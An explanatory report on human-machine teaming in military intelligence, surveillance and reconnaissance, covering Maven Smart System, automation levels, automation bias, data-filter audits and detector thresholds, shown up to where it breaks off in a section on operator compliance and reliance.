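# Human-machine teaming in military intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance: selecting, fusing and recommending under human oversight

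## What ISR teams do and where software enters the work

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the military work of collecting data about a place or an adversary from cameras, radars, radio receivers, documents and people, and turning that data into information for decisions. Surveillance means watching an area over time, reconnaissance means going to look for something in particular, and intelligence is the assessed result. In human-machine teaming, software does part of this work and people do the rest. The software's tasks now include choosing which images reach an analyst, marking possible targets in them, merging reports from several sensors and ranking possible actions. People keep the authority to accept or reject the output, but how well they can exercise it depends on what they can see, how long they have and whether they are still paying attention.

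### One task, from question to report

In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander plans to cross a river in two days and wants to know whether the air-defence battery that scouts saw last week is still on the far bank. Her intelligence officer translates the question into signs that sensors could detect: launcher vehicles of a certain length, a radar switching on, fresh tracks leading into a wood. A collection manager then decides which sensors to use. Requests usually exceed the available flying hours, so a large part of the job is turning requests down. The brigade gets four hours of a drone with a video camera, one pass by a radar satellite and a share of a listening post's time.

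A pilot flies the drone while a sensor operator aims and zooms the camera. Much of the processing that follows has long been automatic. Computers decode the video, stamp each frame with a time and position, and turn the radar echoes into an image. Linguists translate any intercepted speech. An imagery analyst watches the video and writes down what is there ("three vehicles under netting, one possibly a launcher"). An all-source analyst, who weighs every kind of evidence together, compares that note with the radar image, the intercepts and older reports, and concludes that the battery is probably still in place.

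The result may be a report, which the commander reads before perhaps moving her crossing point. It may instead be a target nomination, in which a targeting officer proposes the launcher for attack and attaches its position, its identification, the evidence for that identification and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians. A legal adviser reviews the file, and a commander with the necessary authority approves or refuses the attack. After a strike, someone has to look at the site again, which starts the next task.

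In practice, teams run these steps in parallel and constantly return to earlier ones. An analyst who is unsure can ask the sensor operator for another look. But some lost information is hard to recover later. Nobody at a later step can find a vehicle that the camera never passed over, and the word "possibly" in the imagery analyst's note can easily disappear by the time the launcher is on a target list.

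### Why collection outran viewing

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US military had more drone cameras recording than trained analysts to watch them, and some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. This account comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The military has published no precise figures on the backlog, so CSIS uses one from Maxar, a commercial satellite company. Maxar's chief technology officer said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery, which means that keeping pace would take about 31,000 analysts. The figure is an executive's illustration, and nobody would want every square kilometre of ocean inspected, but hiring could not close the gap even if the real workload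 were much smaller.

Besides having too few people to watch video, ISR teams had trouble bringing their data together. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer in March 2026 that before such software his people spent "like 3 percent of our time actually analyzing" and the other 97 percent getting the data together. CSIS describes analysts consulting disconnected systems with incompatible formats, sometimes using paper printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor's percentages are a founder's recollection rather than the result of a time study, but they suggest that this problem needs a different remedy from unwatched video. Detection software can find trucks in footage that no one has opened, while a shared map can save analysts from spending the day copying coordinates between systems.

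### From labelling video to Maven Smart System

Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017, initially to apply machine learning to drone surveillance footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Google was the first technology partner and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a US data-integration company, replaced it and built what became Maven Smart System (MSS), a platform that puts data feeds, detections and targeting steps into one interface. "Maven" is still the name of the wider programme, which includes the models that recognise targets, while MSS displays their output, among other things. An inspector therefore can't judge how good the models are from the quality of the interface.

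In 2022 the Pentagon divided the work between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took the computer-vision models, and the Chief Digital and AI Office, which paid for the MSS licences and managed the text functions. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote to commanders that MSS would become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition with stable funding, by the end of September. The letter, which Reuters obtained and Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) reported, also moved oversight from the NGA to the Chief Digital and AI Office. That office has been called the Super Intelligence Office since 13 November, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

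Most of what the public knows about the Maven Smart System comes from people with a stake in it. CSIS drew on unpublished Palantir documents, officials' talks and demonstrations, and the interviews in Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*.

Manson reports that the version of Maven at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. In its own demonstrations, Palantir cites more than 150 sources, including satellite imagery, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and signals intelligence. The platform also takes in about six million pages of text a day, according to Defense Department officials cited in Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

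Computer-vision models put a yellow box around each possible target in the imagery. In Palantir's demonstrations, blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Users can confirm or correct the labels, and everything appears on a shared map. The Pentagon's public demonstrations also show the steps that follow. A user selects a detection, sees which aircraft or other weapons are nearby, compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the effect through ISR feeds. Palantir calls the function that matches weapons to targets the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender". Such demonstrations include only correct detections, so they don't show how often the software marks the wrong thing or how a hurried user would notice.

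The language-model tools are newer. Palantir's documents list Maven Threads, which analyses uploaded documents; Maven Agent Studio, which supplies interactive assistants; and Maven Logic, which lets people who do not write code build functions on a language model. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that such models can absorb thousands of detections, look for patterns across time and help analysts develop courses of action. An anonymous NGA official in Manson's book credits them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats both multipliers but gives no accuracy figure with them.

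The word "system" now fits only loosely, as work at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, shows. Its chief data and AI officer said that specialists on the operations floor built about 33 applications in the first two weeks of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 war with Iran, and deployed them in MSS. The team had 24 hours to deliver a first version of each. One application summarized the previous day in about 15 seconds, a task that he said had taken four or five people hours. About half of the 33 remain in use. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, which relays the interview from the trade outlet DefenseScoop, found no second source for the count. If the count is roughly right, operators in March may rely on tools that did not exist when an inspector certified MSS in January.

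The underlying language model can change too. Anthropic's Claude powered these functions when CSIS wrote, but by then the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused contract terms allowing "any lawful use" of its model. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS could not tell which would be used in MSS. A replacement could alter the quality of the summaries without any visible change to the interface.

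James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). His latest figure supersedes the estimate of roughly 80,000 that CSIS extrapolated from Palantir's growth claims. All US combatant commands use the platform, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, and since October every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, can get accounts. The user count is a poor guide to how many trained people look at a detection, because perhaps only a few of these users review targets. The Marines file their situation reports through a Maven application, and the Pentagon is extending the platform to logistics, readiness and budgeting.

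NATO's own version of the Maven Smart System (MSS) reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and has security accreditation for the alliance's classified network, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It can run models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Poland signed for MSS in November 2026, according to Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026). The five-year contract is worth about $300 million.

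Militaries outside the United States also use such software. Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir* reports that Ukraine's forces built Delta, a digital map that gathers drone video, satellite imagery and reports from troops, and that they also use Palantir's software, including against Russian attack drones. Fakti.bg's *Poland signs $300 million deal with Palantir* reports that Poland's defence ministry is developing two systems of its own, AIRON and NEFRYT, which could eventually replace Palantir's tools, and that the Dutch army wants a European alternative by 2028.

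CSIS concludes that MSS can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence concerns speed and how few staff can do the work. The analysis may well be as rigorous as before, but that would have to be measured separately, after identifying exactly which part of the judgement the software has taken over.

### Four stages at which software can take over

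*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is the standard tool for describing where software enters this work. It divides what automation can do into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on that decision. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others. A team might let software label every vehicle in a video and still choose all its targets by hand. The model starts from the premise that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An analyst who used to search footage now checks the software's labels, and can make different mistakes.

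| Stage | ISR work | What the software does | What a person can hardly check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Pointing sensors, keeping or discarding data | Filters and ranks what reaches the screen | Data that never reached the screen |
| Analysing information | Detecting objects, cueing an analyst to them, fusing sources | Draws boxes, merges reports into one map | An object with no box; a weak source behind a confident symbol |
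| Selecting a decision | Choosing where to look next, what to nominate, what to strike it with | Ranks the options | An option missing from the list |
| Acting | Moving the sensor, sending the report or the order | Transmits the choice from the same screen | Almost anything, once a weapon is on its way |

The three researchers used a ten-level scale for the decision stage, running from no assistance to a computer that acts and ignores the person. Levels four to six matter most in ISR. At level four the computer suggests one option, at level five it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level six the person has a limited time to veto the option before the computer acts. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, MSS sits at about level four or just below, giving the user a short list to pick from. A programmer could move it to level five in an afternoon by adding a single button that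 both accepts the top suggestion and sends the order.

The model also shows the limits of a common assurance. According to Newsmax, Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. That can be true of the final decision even when software has chosen which footage the officer saw, supplied the label "launcher" and put one aircraft at the top of the list. Approval at the third stage can only be as good as the results of the first two, unless the officer has the time and the means to check them.

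The four stages are a simplification. For example, a confidence score on a detection looks like analysis, but if the screen hides detections below a certain score, the score also determines what people see.

### What the person is supposed to keep

An overseer needs situation awareness. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined it in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) as perceiving the elements of a scene, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen to them next. The imagery analyst at the river perceives a long vehicle under netting, comprehends that it is a launcher and that the battery has therefore not left, and projects that it could cover the crossing point by tomorrow night. A detector helps with perception but may do little for the other two, so an analyst can have a screen full of correct detections and still not know what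 the enemy is doing. Endsley identified attention and working memory as the critical limits on situation awareness. Handing the search to software should free some of both, but this helps only if the analyst uses the freed attention to interpret the scene rather than to watch a second feed.

Automation complacency means checking an aid less than its error rate warrants. Suppose a detector has boxed every truck correctly for three weeks. The analyst, who also has a chat window to answer and a report to finish, stops scanning the parts of the picture that have no boxes, and she misses a launcher under netting that the detector failed to box. An analyst who rarely checks a detector that rarely errs may be using her attention sensibly, so judging whether she checks too little requires knowing the detector's actual error rate and how much harm a miss would do. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in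 *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as they do on an ordinary shift on an operations floor.

Automation bias means following a wrong recommendation, or failing to act because the aid gave no prompt. Here the detector labels a water tanker as a missile launcher, and the analyst looks at the tanker but passes the label on anyway. This is in one way the more worrying failure, because the analyst looked at the evidence against the label and still accepted it. An audit log would record that a human had reviewed the detection.

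Automation bias and complacency overlap, and researchers draw the line between them in different places. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, treat wrong advice as the trigger for automation bias and missing advice as the test of complacency. They gave participants a decision aid in a simulated process-control task. The aid worked perfectly for several trials, then failed without warning, giving one group no advice and another group wrong advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. The effect may not be the same size in ISR work, where analysts look for targets such as launchers rather than run a simulated plant. But if wrong advice is also more harmful there, a confident false label is a greater risk to an ISR team than a detector that visibly goes offline, since an analyst who sees a blank screen knows to start looking.

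### Teammate or tool

Researchers disagree about whether "teaming" is the right word for analysts' use of this software. Those who treat the software as a teammate argue that people work well together when each can predict what the others will do, announces changes of plan and can be redirected partway through a task. Software that lacks these qualities is hard to work with even when it is accurate, so they think the word sets a useful standard for designers. Language-model assistants have strengthened their case, because an analyst can ask them follow-up questions, which was not possible with software that only drew boxes around objects in an image.

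The other camp says that a person supervises a tool, because no detector shares the team's purpose or answers for mistakes as a colleague does. They worry that the word "teammate" encourages operators to trust software as they would a colleague who speaks up when unsure, and that it blurs responsibility after a bad strike. They also reject the assumption that more automation has to mean less human control. Stamping coordinates on video frames, for example, is fully automatic and doesn't reduce the analyst's control.

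Designers who want the software to be a teammate and those who want it to be a tool would ask for many of the same features, such as a visible measure of uncertainty and an easy way to correct a label. They disagree about how much the software should do on its own. Those who want a teammate might let it redirect a drone's camera, or hold back alerts when the analyst seems busy. The others would leave both choices to the analyst, because software that adjusts itself to its user is harder to predict and audit. For target review, treating the software as a tool under human supervision seems the better fit, since law and command assign the decision to a person. This approach assumes that the supervisor is able to supervise, which being given the role does not guarantee.

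## Choosing which data reach a person

Software can keep an image from an analyst at several stages. A scheduler may never assign a satellite to take it, a filter may delete it, or a ranking algorithm may place it so low in the queue that the analyst never sees it.

### Using one sensor to point another

Tipping and cueing means using one sensor's data to decide where another should look. A listening post picks up a radar near the river, for instance, and a drone turns its camera to the spot. Weissman, Ivry and Cohen (2025), in *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence*, automate the process for satellites that photograph ships. A tip in their system is an alert with a place, a time and a priority, and a cue is the imaging order that follows. (Image analysts also call a mark on the screen a cue, which is a different thing.)

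The tips come from the positions that ships broadcast. A model forecasts where each ship will be up to an hour later, and a ship more than 3 km from its forecast position produces a tip. Half of the tip's priority depends on how far the ship has strayed. It is calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the 3 km threshold to the error, so a ship 4 km off scores 0.25 and one 12 km off scores 0.75. The other half is urgency, which is higher when the forecast goes stale sooner, although every ship in the trial had the same urgency. The value of taking the picture then falls by about 18% an hour.

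The analyst no longer sees ships that behave as forecast, including a smuggling ship that keeps to the shipping lane. If a ship has switched off its transponder, the model has no position to compare with its forecast, so this rule can't flag that ship either.

Tips then compete for sensor time. A scheduler looks for the set of imaging tasks with the highest total value, given when each satellite can see each place and how long it takes to turn between targets. Weissman and colleagues simulated one evening with three satellites and 104 tasks, four from real ship tracks and 100 at invented sites. Depending on a setting, the scheduler fitted in 81 to 83 tasks and left 21 to 23 places unphotographed. The schedule with 83 tasks had a slightly lower total value than one with 81, so the number of completed tasks is a poor measure of a schedule. The simulation allowed imaging through any amount of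 cloud, so a real evening would probably yield fewer usable pictures.

A refused task at least leaves a record that someone asked for a picture and didn't get one, but filtering after collection often leaves no comparable record.

### Filters, queues and summaries

Some filters run on the aircraft because the radio link can't carry everything the camera records. The obvious example is wide-area motion imagery, which covers a small city at about half a metre per pixel and one or two frames a second. *Application of the Augmented Operator Function Model for Developing Cognitive Metrics* (Paul, Fendley and Gibbs, 2013), a study for the US Air Force, describes software that sends moving or warm objects in high quality and the rest of the scene in much lower quality. The analyst loses detail in everything still and cool, which could include some of the signs that analysts in the same study looked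 for on roads, such as disturbed earth or a drainage culvert that could hide a bomb.

Analysts can also draw "exclusion zones" in which the software ignores movements of a few pixels between frames, which filters out the swaying of trees. But a person walking at a normal pace covers about three pixels a second in wide-area imagery, so at one frame a second a carelessly drawn zone could also hide people on foot.

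Other filters work on stored video. The US Army's Advanced Video Activity Analytics system rates groups of frames from 1 to 14 for image quality and lets analysts exclude low-rated footage from a search. *Cognitive Load Assessment for Intelligence Analysts through FMV (FMV) Analytics* (Wilson and Patel, 2015) describes a test at Fort Huachuca in which analysts had ten minutes to search for targets in each of four scenarios, two with the filter and two without. The test measured, among other things, how long they took to find the main target and what share of the targets they found. This is a sensible way to learn whether a filter saves work, but it can reveal what the filter loses only if some of the targets are in poor footage. That limitation matters because in real operations the only video of a launcher may well be blurred.

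A ranked queue sorts items by a score, which might combine a detector's confidence with the age of the image and its distance from a place of interest. The queue keeps every item, but an analyst who gets through 200 in a shift won't see those ranked lower.

A summary selects which parts of a text reach the reader. Nobody can read everything the Maven Smart System takes in, so nearly everyone who uses that text will read a summary of it. A language model usually shows no score for what it keeps. The choice depends on its training and instructions, and the reader loses whatever the model treated as minor, which might be the one patrol report that contradicts nine others or a source's remark that he heard the story second-hand.

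### What one more look is worth

All these scores are proxies for the value of information, which is how much looking at one more item is expected to improve a decision, minus the effort of looking.

Suppose the brigade commander at the river thinks there is a 40% chance that the air-defence battery is still there. Crossing at the planned point means a loss of 100, on whatever scale she uses, if the battery is there and no loss if it has gone. A detour means a loss of 20 either way. On what she knows now, the planned crossing has an expected loss of 40, so she takes the detour. If a drone could tell her for certain whether the battery was there, she would detour only when it was, which would cut her expected loss from 20 to 8, an improvement of 12. If the drone is needed for an hour and another unit loses 5 by going without it, the net value of looking is 7.

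Real sensors are less accurate than this. Suppose the camera finds the battery 80% of the time when it is there and reports one 10% of the time when it isn't. The expected cost after looking is now about 15.6, an improvement of only 4.4, so the flight is no longer worth making. If the commander had already been 90% sure of the battery, this camera would have been worth nothing to her, because even after a search that found nothing, the probability of a battery would be two-thirds and she would still take the detour.

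Few ISR teams could estimate such numbers with confidence, but a supervisor can still use the idea to test a score by asking whether anyone would act differently after seeing the item. The ship-tracking score doesn't account for this. It ranks a ship 12 km off course above one 4 km off course even if nobody would act on either. The scheduler also adds up the values of the pictures, although an analyst will usually learn less from a second picture of the same ship than from the first.

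Bakdash, Pizzocaro and Preece (2013), in *Human Factors in Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance*, interviewed 14 US soldiers who had worked with ISR on deployment, and reported that collection without a stated question very rarely produced anything useful. Schaffner (2016), in *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems in Low-UDR Operations*, argued that automation suits radar warning or phone records, where there are few kinds of signal and someone has defined the target in advance, much better than open-ended video surveillance. His view that software would not cope with open-ended scenes for the foreseeable future is now badly outdated, because models can answer free-form questions about images. But someone still has to supply the question, and a score built for one question will keep selecting data for it, without warning, after the question changes.

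A scheduler that scored drones on image quality alone would also leave out the drawbacks of flying them, such as noise. The soldiers called some drones "flying lawnmowers" because people on the ground could hear them. Noise can give away nearby troops, though it can also be useful as a show of presence.

### What crews need to know about the selection

Paul and colleagues interviewed three analysts who worked with ordinary full-motion video and watched four wide-area analysts work through simulated missions. The full-motion analysts filtered very little. They messaged the unit they were supporting about every possible sign of a threat as soon as they saw it, then explained why it might matter, and the unit later confirmed or rejected it. Software that held back weak signs would change this arrangement, possibly without either side noticing.

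The wide-area analysts had to follow several views and events at once, and the study concluded that constant call-outs would not work for them. It proposed a display with two stacks, one for developing events that the analyst isn't ready to report and one for events already reported. Inactive events would collapse to save space but stay available. When asked which behaviours indicated a threat, the analysts couldn't list them and said that they depended on what was normal in the area. For example, an empty market on a morning when it should be busy is a warning, but a filter that keeps only moving objects would miss it.

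Operators of sensor schedulers want to know why the schedule looks as it does. Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, studied MACHINA, a US Space Force system that divides a global network of telescopes among objects in orbit. They interviewed its developers and future users (eight people according to the text, seven according to the table). The interviewees wanted to see which objectives had produced the schedule and how it would unfold before it ran, partly because observations often failed for reasons that users couldn't see. They also wanted to know how often the telescopes returned to an object and how much of the time the system missed the target rate for these returns. One warned that the current system would confuse two satellites if they swapped places between observations.

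Operators wanted to mark certain observations as critical and be alerted only when one of those was missed. They did not want an alarm for every failure, since missed observations are routine and the next pass often makes up for them. They also wanted to set the priorities themselves, because an operator may know about a political event or a change in the commander's intent that the scheduler has no data on.

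Bakdash and colleagues found that the soldiers in their study had no single display showing where all the air and ground sensors were, and some admitted they didn't know what particular sensors could do. Without that knowledge, it is very hard to tell why a patch of map is empty. There may have been no sensor there, cloud may have blocked the sensor's view, a filter may have removed the image, or an analyst may have looked and found nothing. Only the last is evidence that the battery has left, so a display should distinguish it from the other three.

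These three are small interview studies, and two of them deal partly with tools that people hoped to have. They are good evidence of what crews find confusing, but none included an experiment to test whether the extra information would help crews catch more selection errors.

### Auditing what the filter threw away

An analyst who sees a cow flagged as a launcher can correct the mistake, but even a diligent analyst cannot tell when a filter has discarded a picture of a launcher, because the screen looks the same as if there had been no launcher. Operators' complaints will therefore make a filter look better than it is, since operators can complain only about what they see. The remedy is to have a person check a random sample of the discarded items.

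Suppose a filter passes 10,000 of a day's 100,000 images to analysts and discards the other 90,000. An analyst examines 300 randomly chosen discards and finds no missed objects. If a share p of the discards contained one, the chance of drawing 300 clean images would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, and lower when p is higher, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the share of discards with a missed object. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. If n random checks find nothing, the upper bound is about 3/n, here 3/300.

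One per cent of the 90,000 discarded images is 900 images, each with at least one object that nobody saw. If the 10,000 images that reached the analysts contained 400 real objects, the audit can't rule out that the filter discarded more than two-thirds of all the objects. When real objects are rare, even a small share of the discarded images can contain more of them than people found, which is known as the base-rate problem.

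Larger samples help in direct proportion to the work, as the following figures show for 90,000 discards and ten seconds of review per image.

| Images checked, no miss found | Upper bound on miss share | Missed objects still possible | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 900 | 50 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 270 | nearly 3 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 90 | over 8 hours |
| 9,000 | 0.03% | 30 | 25 hours |

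Finding one missed object in 300 images raises the best estimate of missed objects among all the discards to 300, and the upper bound to about 1,400. The team should then check what kind of object was missed and, if it still has the discarded images, run them all again with a looser filter.

Stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the discards into groups and samples each separately, makes better use of the same 50 minutes when some discards matter more than others. Suppose 6,000 of the 90,000 images show the strip around the river crossing. A plain random sample of 300 would include only about 20 of them, and even if all 20 were clean, the strip could still contain roughly 830 missed objects. If all 300 came from the strip and were clean, that number would fall to about 60. But the auditor would then learn nothing about the other 84,000 images, so some of the sample should still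 come from there.

Auditors can also group discards by score. Ordinary mistakes are most likely among images just below the cut-off. But a launcher under an unfamiliar kind of netting may have scored close to zero, and an audit that checks only images near the cut-off would miss it.

The arithmetic assumes that the reviewer recognises every missed object. If she spots only 80% of them, the bound for 300 images rises from 900 to about 1,125. It also assumes that the images are independent. Three hundred consecutive frames of one field are closer to one check than to 300, so with video the auditor should sample clips from different times and places. The result applies only to that day's conditions and that version of the filter, so a clean audit in July is weak evidence of how the filter performs in snow.

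Auditing a filter also requires some of the data it discards. A filter on an aircraft that deletes data before transmission has to keep or send a random share at full quality, and sending it uses some of the bandwidth the filter was meant to save. With summaries, tracing sentences back to their sources will catch inventions but not omissions. To find omissions, an auditor has to start from randomly chosen source reports and check whether anything important in them is missing from the summary.

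### Ranking or filtering, rules or learned scores

Where storage and bandwidth allow, ranking is usually safer than hard filtering, because an analyst with spare time can still find an item that was scored too low, which a filter would have removed. Filtering makes sense when the link is too narrow to carry everything, or when an audit has shown that the discarded items, such as blank frames, are nearly always worthless.

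If analysts never finish a queue, it filters out the items they don't reach, and the cut-off depends on how busy the shift is. The display should show how many items remain unseen and how old they are. A team can also reserve one place in twenty for an item drawn at random from the lower part of the queue. An analyst who views 200 items a shift then checks ten of these, so thirty shifts produce a sample of 300 without anyone setting aside time for an audit. However, a sample gathered over a month will average over any changes during that month.

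The score can come from fixed rules or from learning. A rule such as "show every vehicle longer than eight metres within two kilometres of the crossing" is easy to inspect, and an operator can work out what it will miss. But someone has to write the rule, and the wide-area analysts could not put into words what they looked for. A score learned from examples can capture such patterns. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) sketches a system of this kind for intelligence work, as a research goal. Today's analysts set up their own searches and filters. The proposed system would learn from those searches, suggest material without being asked and improve as analysts rated what it found.

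The ratings are the weak point because analysts can rate only what they see. An item that the system wrongly holds back never gets the rating that would correct the error. If analysts seldom see images from the northern bank, the system has little chance to learn that the northern bank matters. Random audits help here too, because they supply ratings for items that the score would have held back. A learned score can also change between shifts, and then the operator cannot rely on a sense of its gaps or on last month's audit.

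Fixed rules can be combined with a learned score. The rules guarantee that certain items reach a person, such as anything from the strip around the crossing, and the score orders the rest. But the guaranteed list has to stay short. If every section of the staff adds the items it wants, the analyst will again have a queue she can't finish, and the order of the guaranteed items will start to matter as much as the guarantee.

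## Setting a detector's alert threshold

A detector scores each place in an image that might be a launcher or a truck, and the software draws a box on the analyst's screen around every candidate that scores above a threshold somebody has set. Lowering the threshold puts boxes around more launchers but also produces more false alarms, such as boxes around barns. The threshold determines how many of these cues arrive in a shift, how many of them are right and, after a few days, how seriously the analysts take them.

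### Hits, false alarms and two bell curves

Signal detection theory is the standard way to analyse this choice. An early use was studying radar operators in the Second World War, according to Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory*. An image tile either contains the object or doesn't, and the detector either flags the tile or doesn't, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Object present | Object absent |
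|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the tile | Hit | False alarm |
| Detector stays silent | Miss | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of real objects that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of empty tiles that it flags. People easily confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which can be a very different number.

Suppose an engineer plots the scores of thousands of empty tiles and gets something like a bell curve. The scores of tiles with a launcher form another bell curve further to the right. The curves overlap because some barns and launchers look alike. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the detector does no better than chance, and at 3 the curves barely overlap. The criterion is where the threshold cuts across the curves. Moving it to the right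 gives fewer false alarms but more misses, and moving it to the left does the opposite. Reducing both requires a better detector or a clearer image.

A tester can calculate sensitivity as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 98% about 2). A tester learns very little about a detector from its hit rate alone, because any detector can reach 100% by flagging every tile.

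In *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out that standard signal detection theory measures accuracy separately from bias, and that the same measures work for a machine, a person or the two together. They also note that, in the standard theory, signal and noise don't overlap. In ISR, many cases fall in between, such as a burnt-out launcher or a launcher chassis with no tubes. Whoever scores a detector has to decide which of these count as launchers, and the published hit rate may depend a good deal on that decision.

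### What rarity and costs do to the best threshold

Suppose a miss causes a loss of M, a false alarm causes a loss of F and a correct answer causes no loss. If a tile with a given score has a probability q of containing the object, leaving it unflagged has an expected loss of q × M, and flagging it has an expected loss of (1 − q) × F. Flagging has the lower expected loss whenever q is greater than F / (F + M). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag any tile with more than a 1% chance of containing the object.

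Textbooks usually express the rule as a likelihood ratio, β, which is how many times likelier a score is for a tile with the object than for an empty one. For a base rate p, the optimal value is:

β* = ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

If one tile in 1,000 contains a launcher and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, β* is 999/99, or about 10. Even then, the detector should alert only when the score is at least ten times as likely for a tile with a launcher as for an empty tile. The threshold should be higher for rarer objects and lower when misses are worse relative to false alarms.

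Estimating M and F honestly is harder than using the formula. If a cue only sends a drone for a second look, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of flying. If the cue leads to a target nomination, a false alarm that gets through review may kill people unconnected to the enemy battery. A detector that serves both purposes needs two thresholds, and an inspector who finds only one should ask which purpose it suits.

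### Ten launchers in 10,000 tiles

Suppose a day's imagery is divided into 10,000 tiles, ten of which contain a launcher. At a low threshold, the detector has a 90% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate. It flags nine of those ten tiles, but also about 200 of the 9,990 empty ones. Only about 4% of the flagged tiles contain a launcher. An analyst who has heard "90% detection, 2% false alarms" will probably expect a much higher proportion.

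At a high threshold, with a 60% hit rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, she gets six true cues and about ten false ones. About 38% of her cues are now correct, but the detector leaves four launchers unmarked. Both settings correspond to a d′ of about 3.3, so they could belong to the same detector. In that case, the bell curves can be used to calculate the hit and false-alarm rates for any threshold in between.

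| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True cues | False cues | Share of cues that are right | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 2% | 9 | about 200 | 4% | 1 |
| Middle | 78% | 0.5% | 7.8 | about 50 | 13% | 2.2 |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 6 | about 10 | 38% | 4 |

At the low threshold, the detector finds three more launchers than at the high one but also produces 190 more false cues, or about 63 for each extra launcher. At 20 seconds a cue, an analyst would spend about 21 minutes checking false cues for each extra launcher. Most commanders would accept that if the launchers could reach the river crossing, but not if the objects were parked trucks.

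Overall accuracy, the share of all tiles that the detector gets right, is useless for this choice because a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.9%, compared with 98.0% at the low threshold and 99.86% at the high one.

### The analyst as a second detector

The calculation so far treats the detector's output as final. In practice an analyst accepts or rejects each cue, so the system has two stages, each with its own sensitivity and criterion. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled such two-stage systems mathematically and showed that the threshold designers usually choose, which gives the automated part its best balance of hits and false alarms, isn't the best one for the whole system. They also showed that adjusting the threshold to the operator's workload can improve the whole system's performance a great deal.

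The tile example shows why workload matters. Suppose the analyst has 20 minutes, enough to check 60 cues. At the low threshold, 209 cues arrive. If she checks them in no particular order, she reaches 29% and sees between two and three launchers. At the high threshold, she checks all 16 cues and sees six launchers. At the middle threshold, she has just enough time to check all 58 cues and sees nearly eight. An engineer who looked only at the detector and cared mostly about misses would have picked the low threshold, the worst of the three for this analyst.

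If she could sort the 209 cues by score and start at the top, she would get almost the same result as with the middle threshold. She can do this with stored images, but with live video she has to handle cues in the order they appear.

A lower threshold can be worthwhile when an analyst has more time, because she can remove false alarms just by looking at them. How many she removes depends on whether she makes the same mistakes as the detector. Sorkin and Woods treated the person and the machine as two noisy, partly correlated channels. If a water tanker looks like a launcher to both, her check adds little. If the detector works from radar and she looks at an ordinary photograph, their errors should overlap less.

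She should also demand less evidence after a cue than before it. In the example, a cue raises the probability of a launcher from 0.1% to 4% or 38%, depending on the threshold. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) summarises earlier research suggesting that people adjust in the right direction but not far enough.

### What false alarms and misses do to operators

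The threshold also affects how operators behave. Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when the aid alerts, from reliance, which is not acting when it doesn't. In principle the two should be independent. How readily an analyst acts on a cue should depend only on how often cues are right, and how far she trusts that an unmarked image is empty should depend only on how often such images are. False alarms should then reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance.

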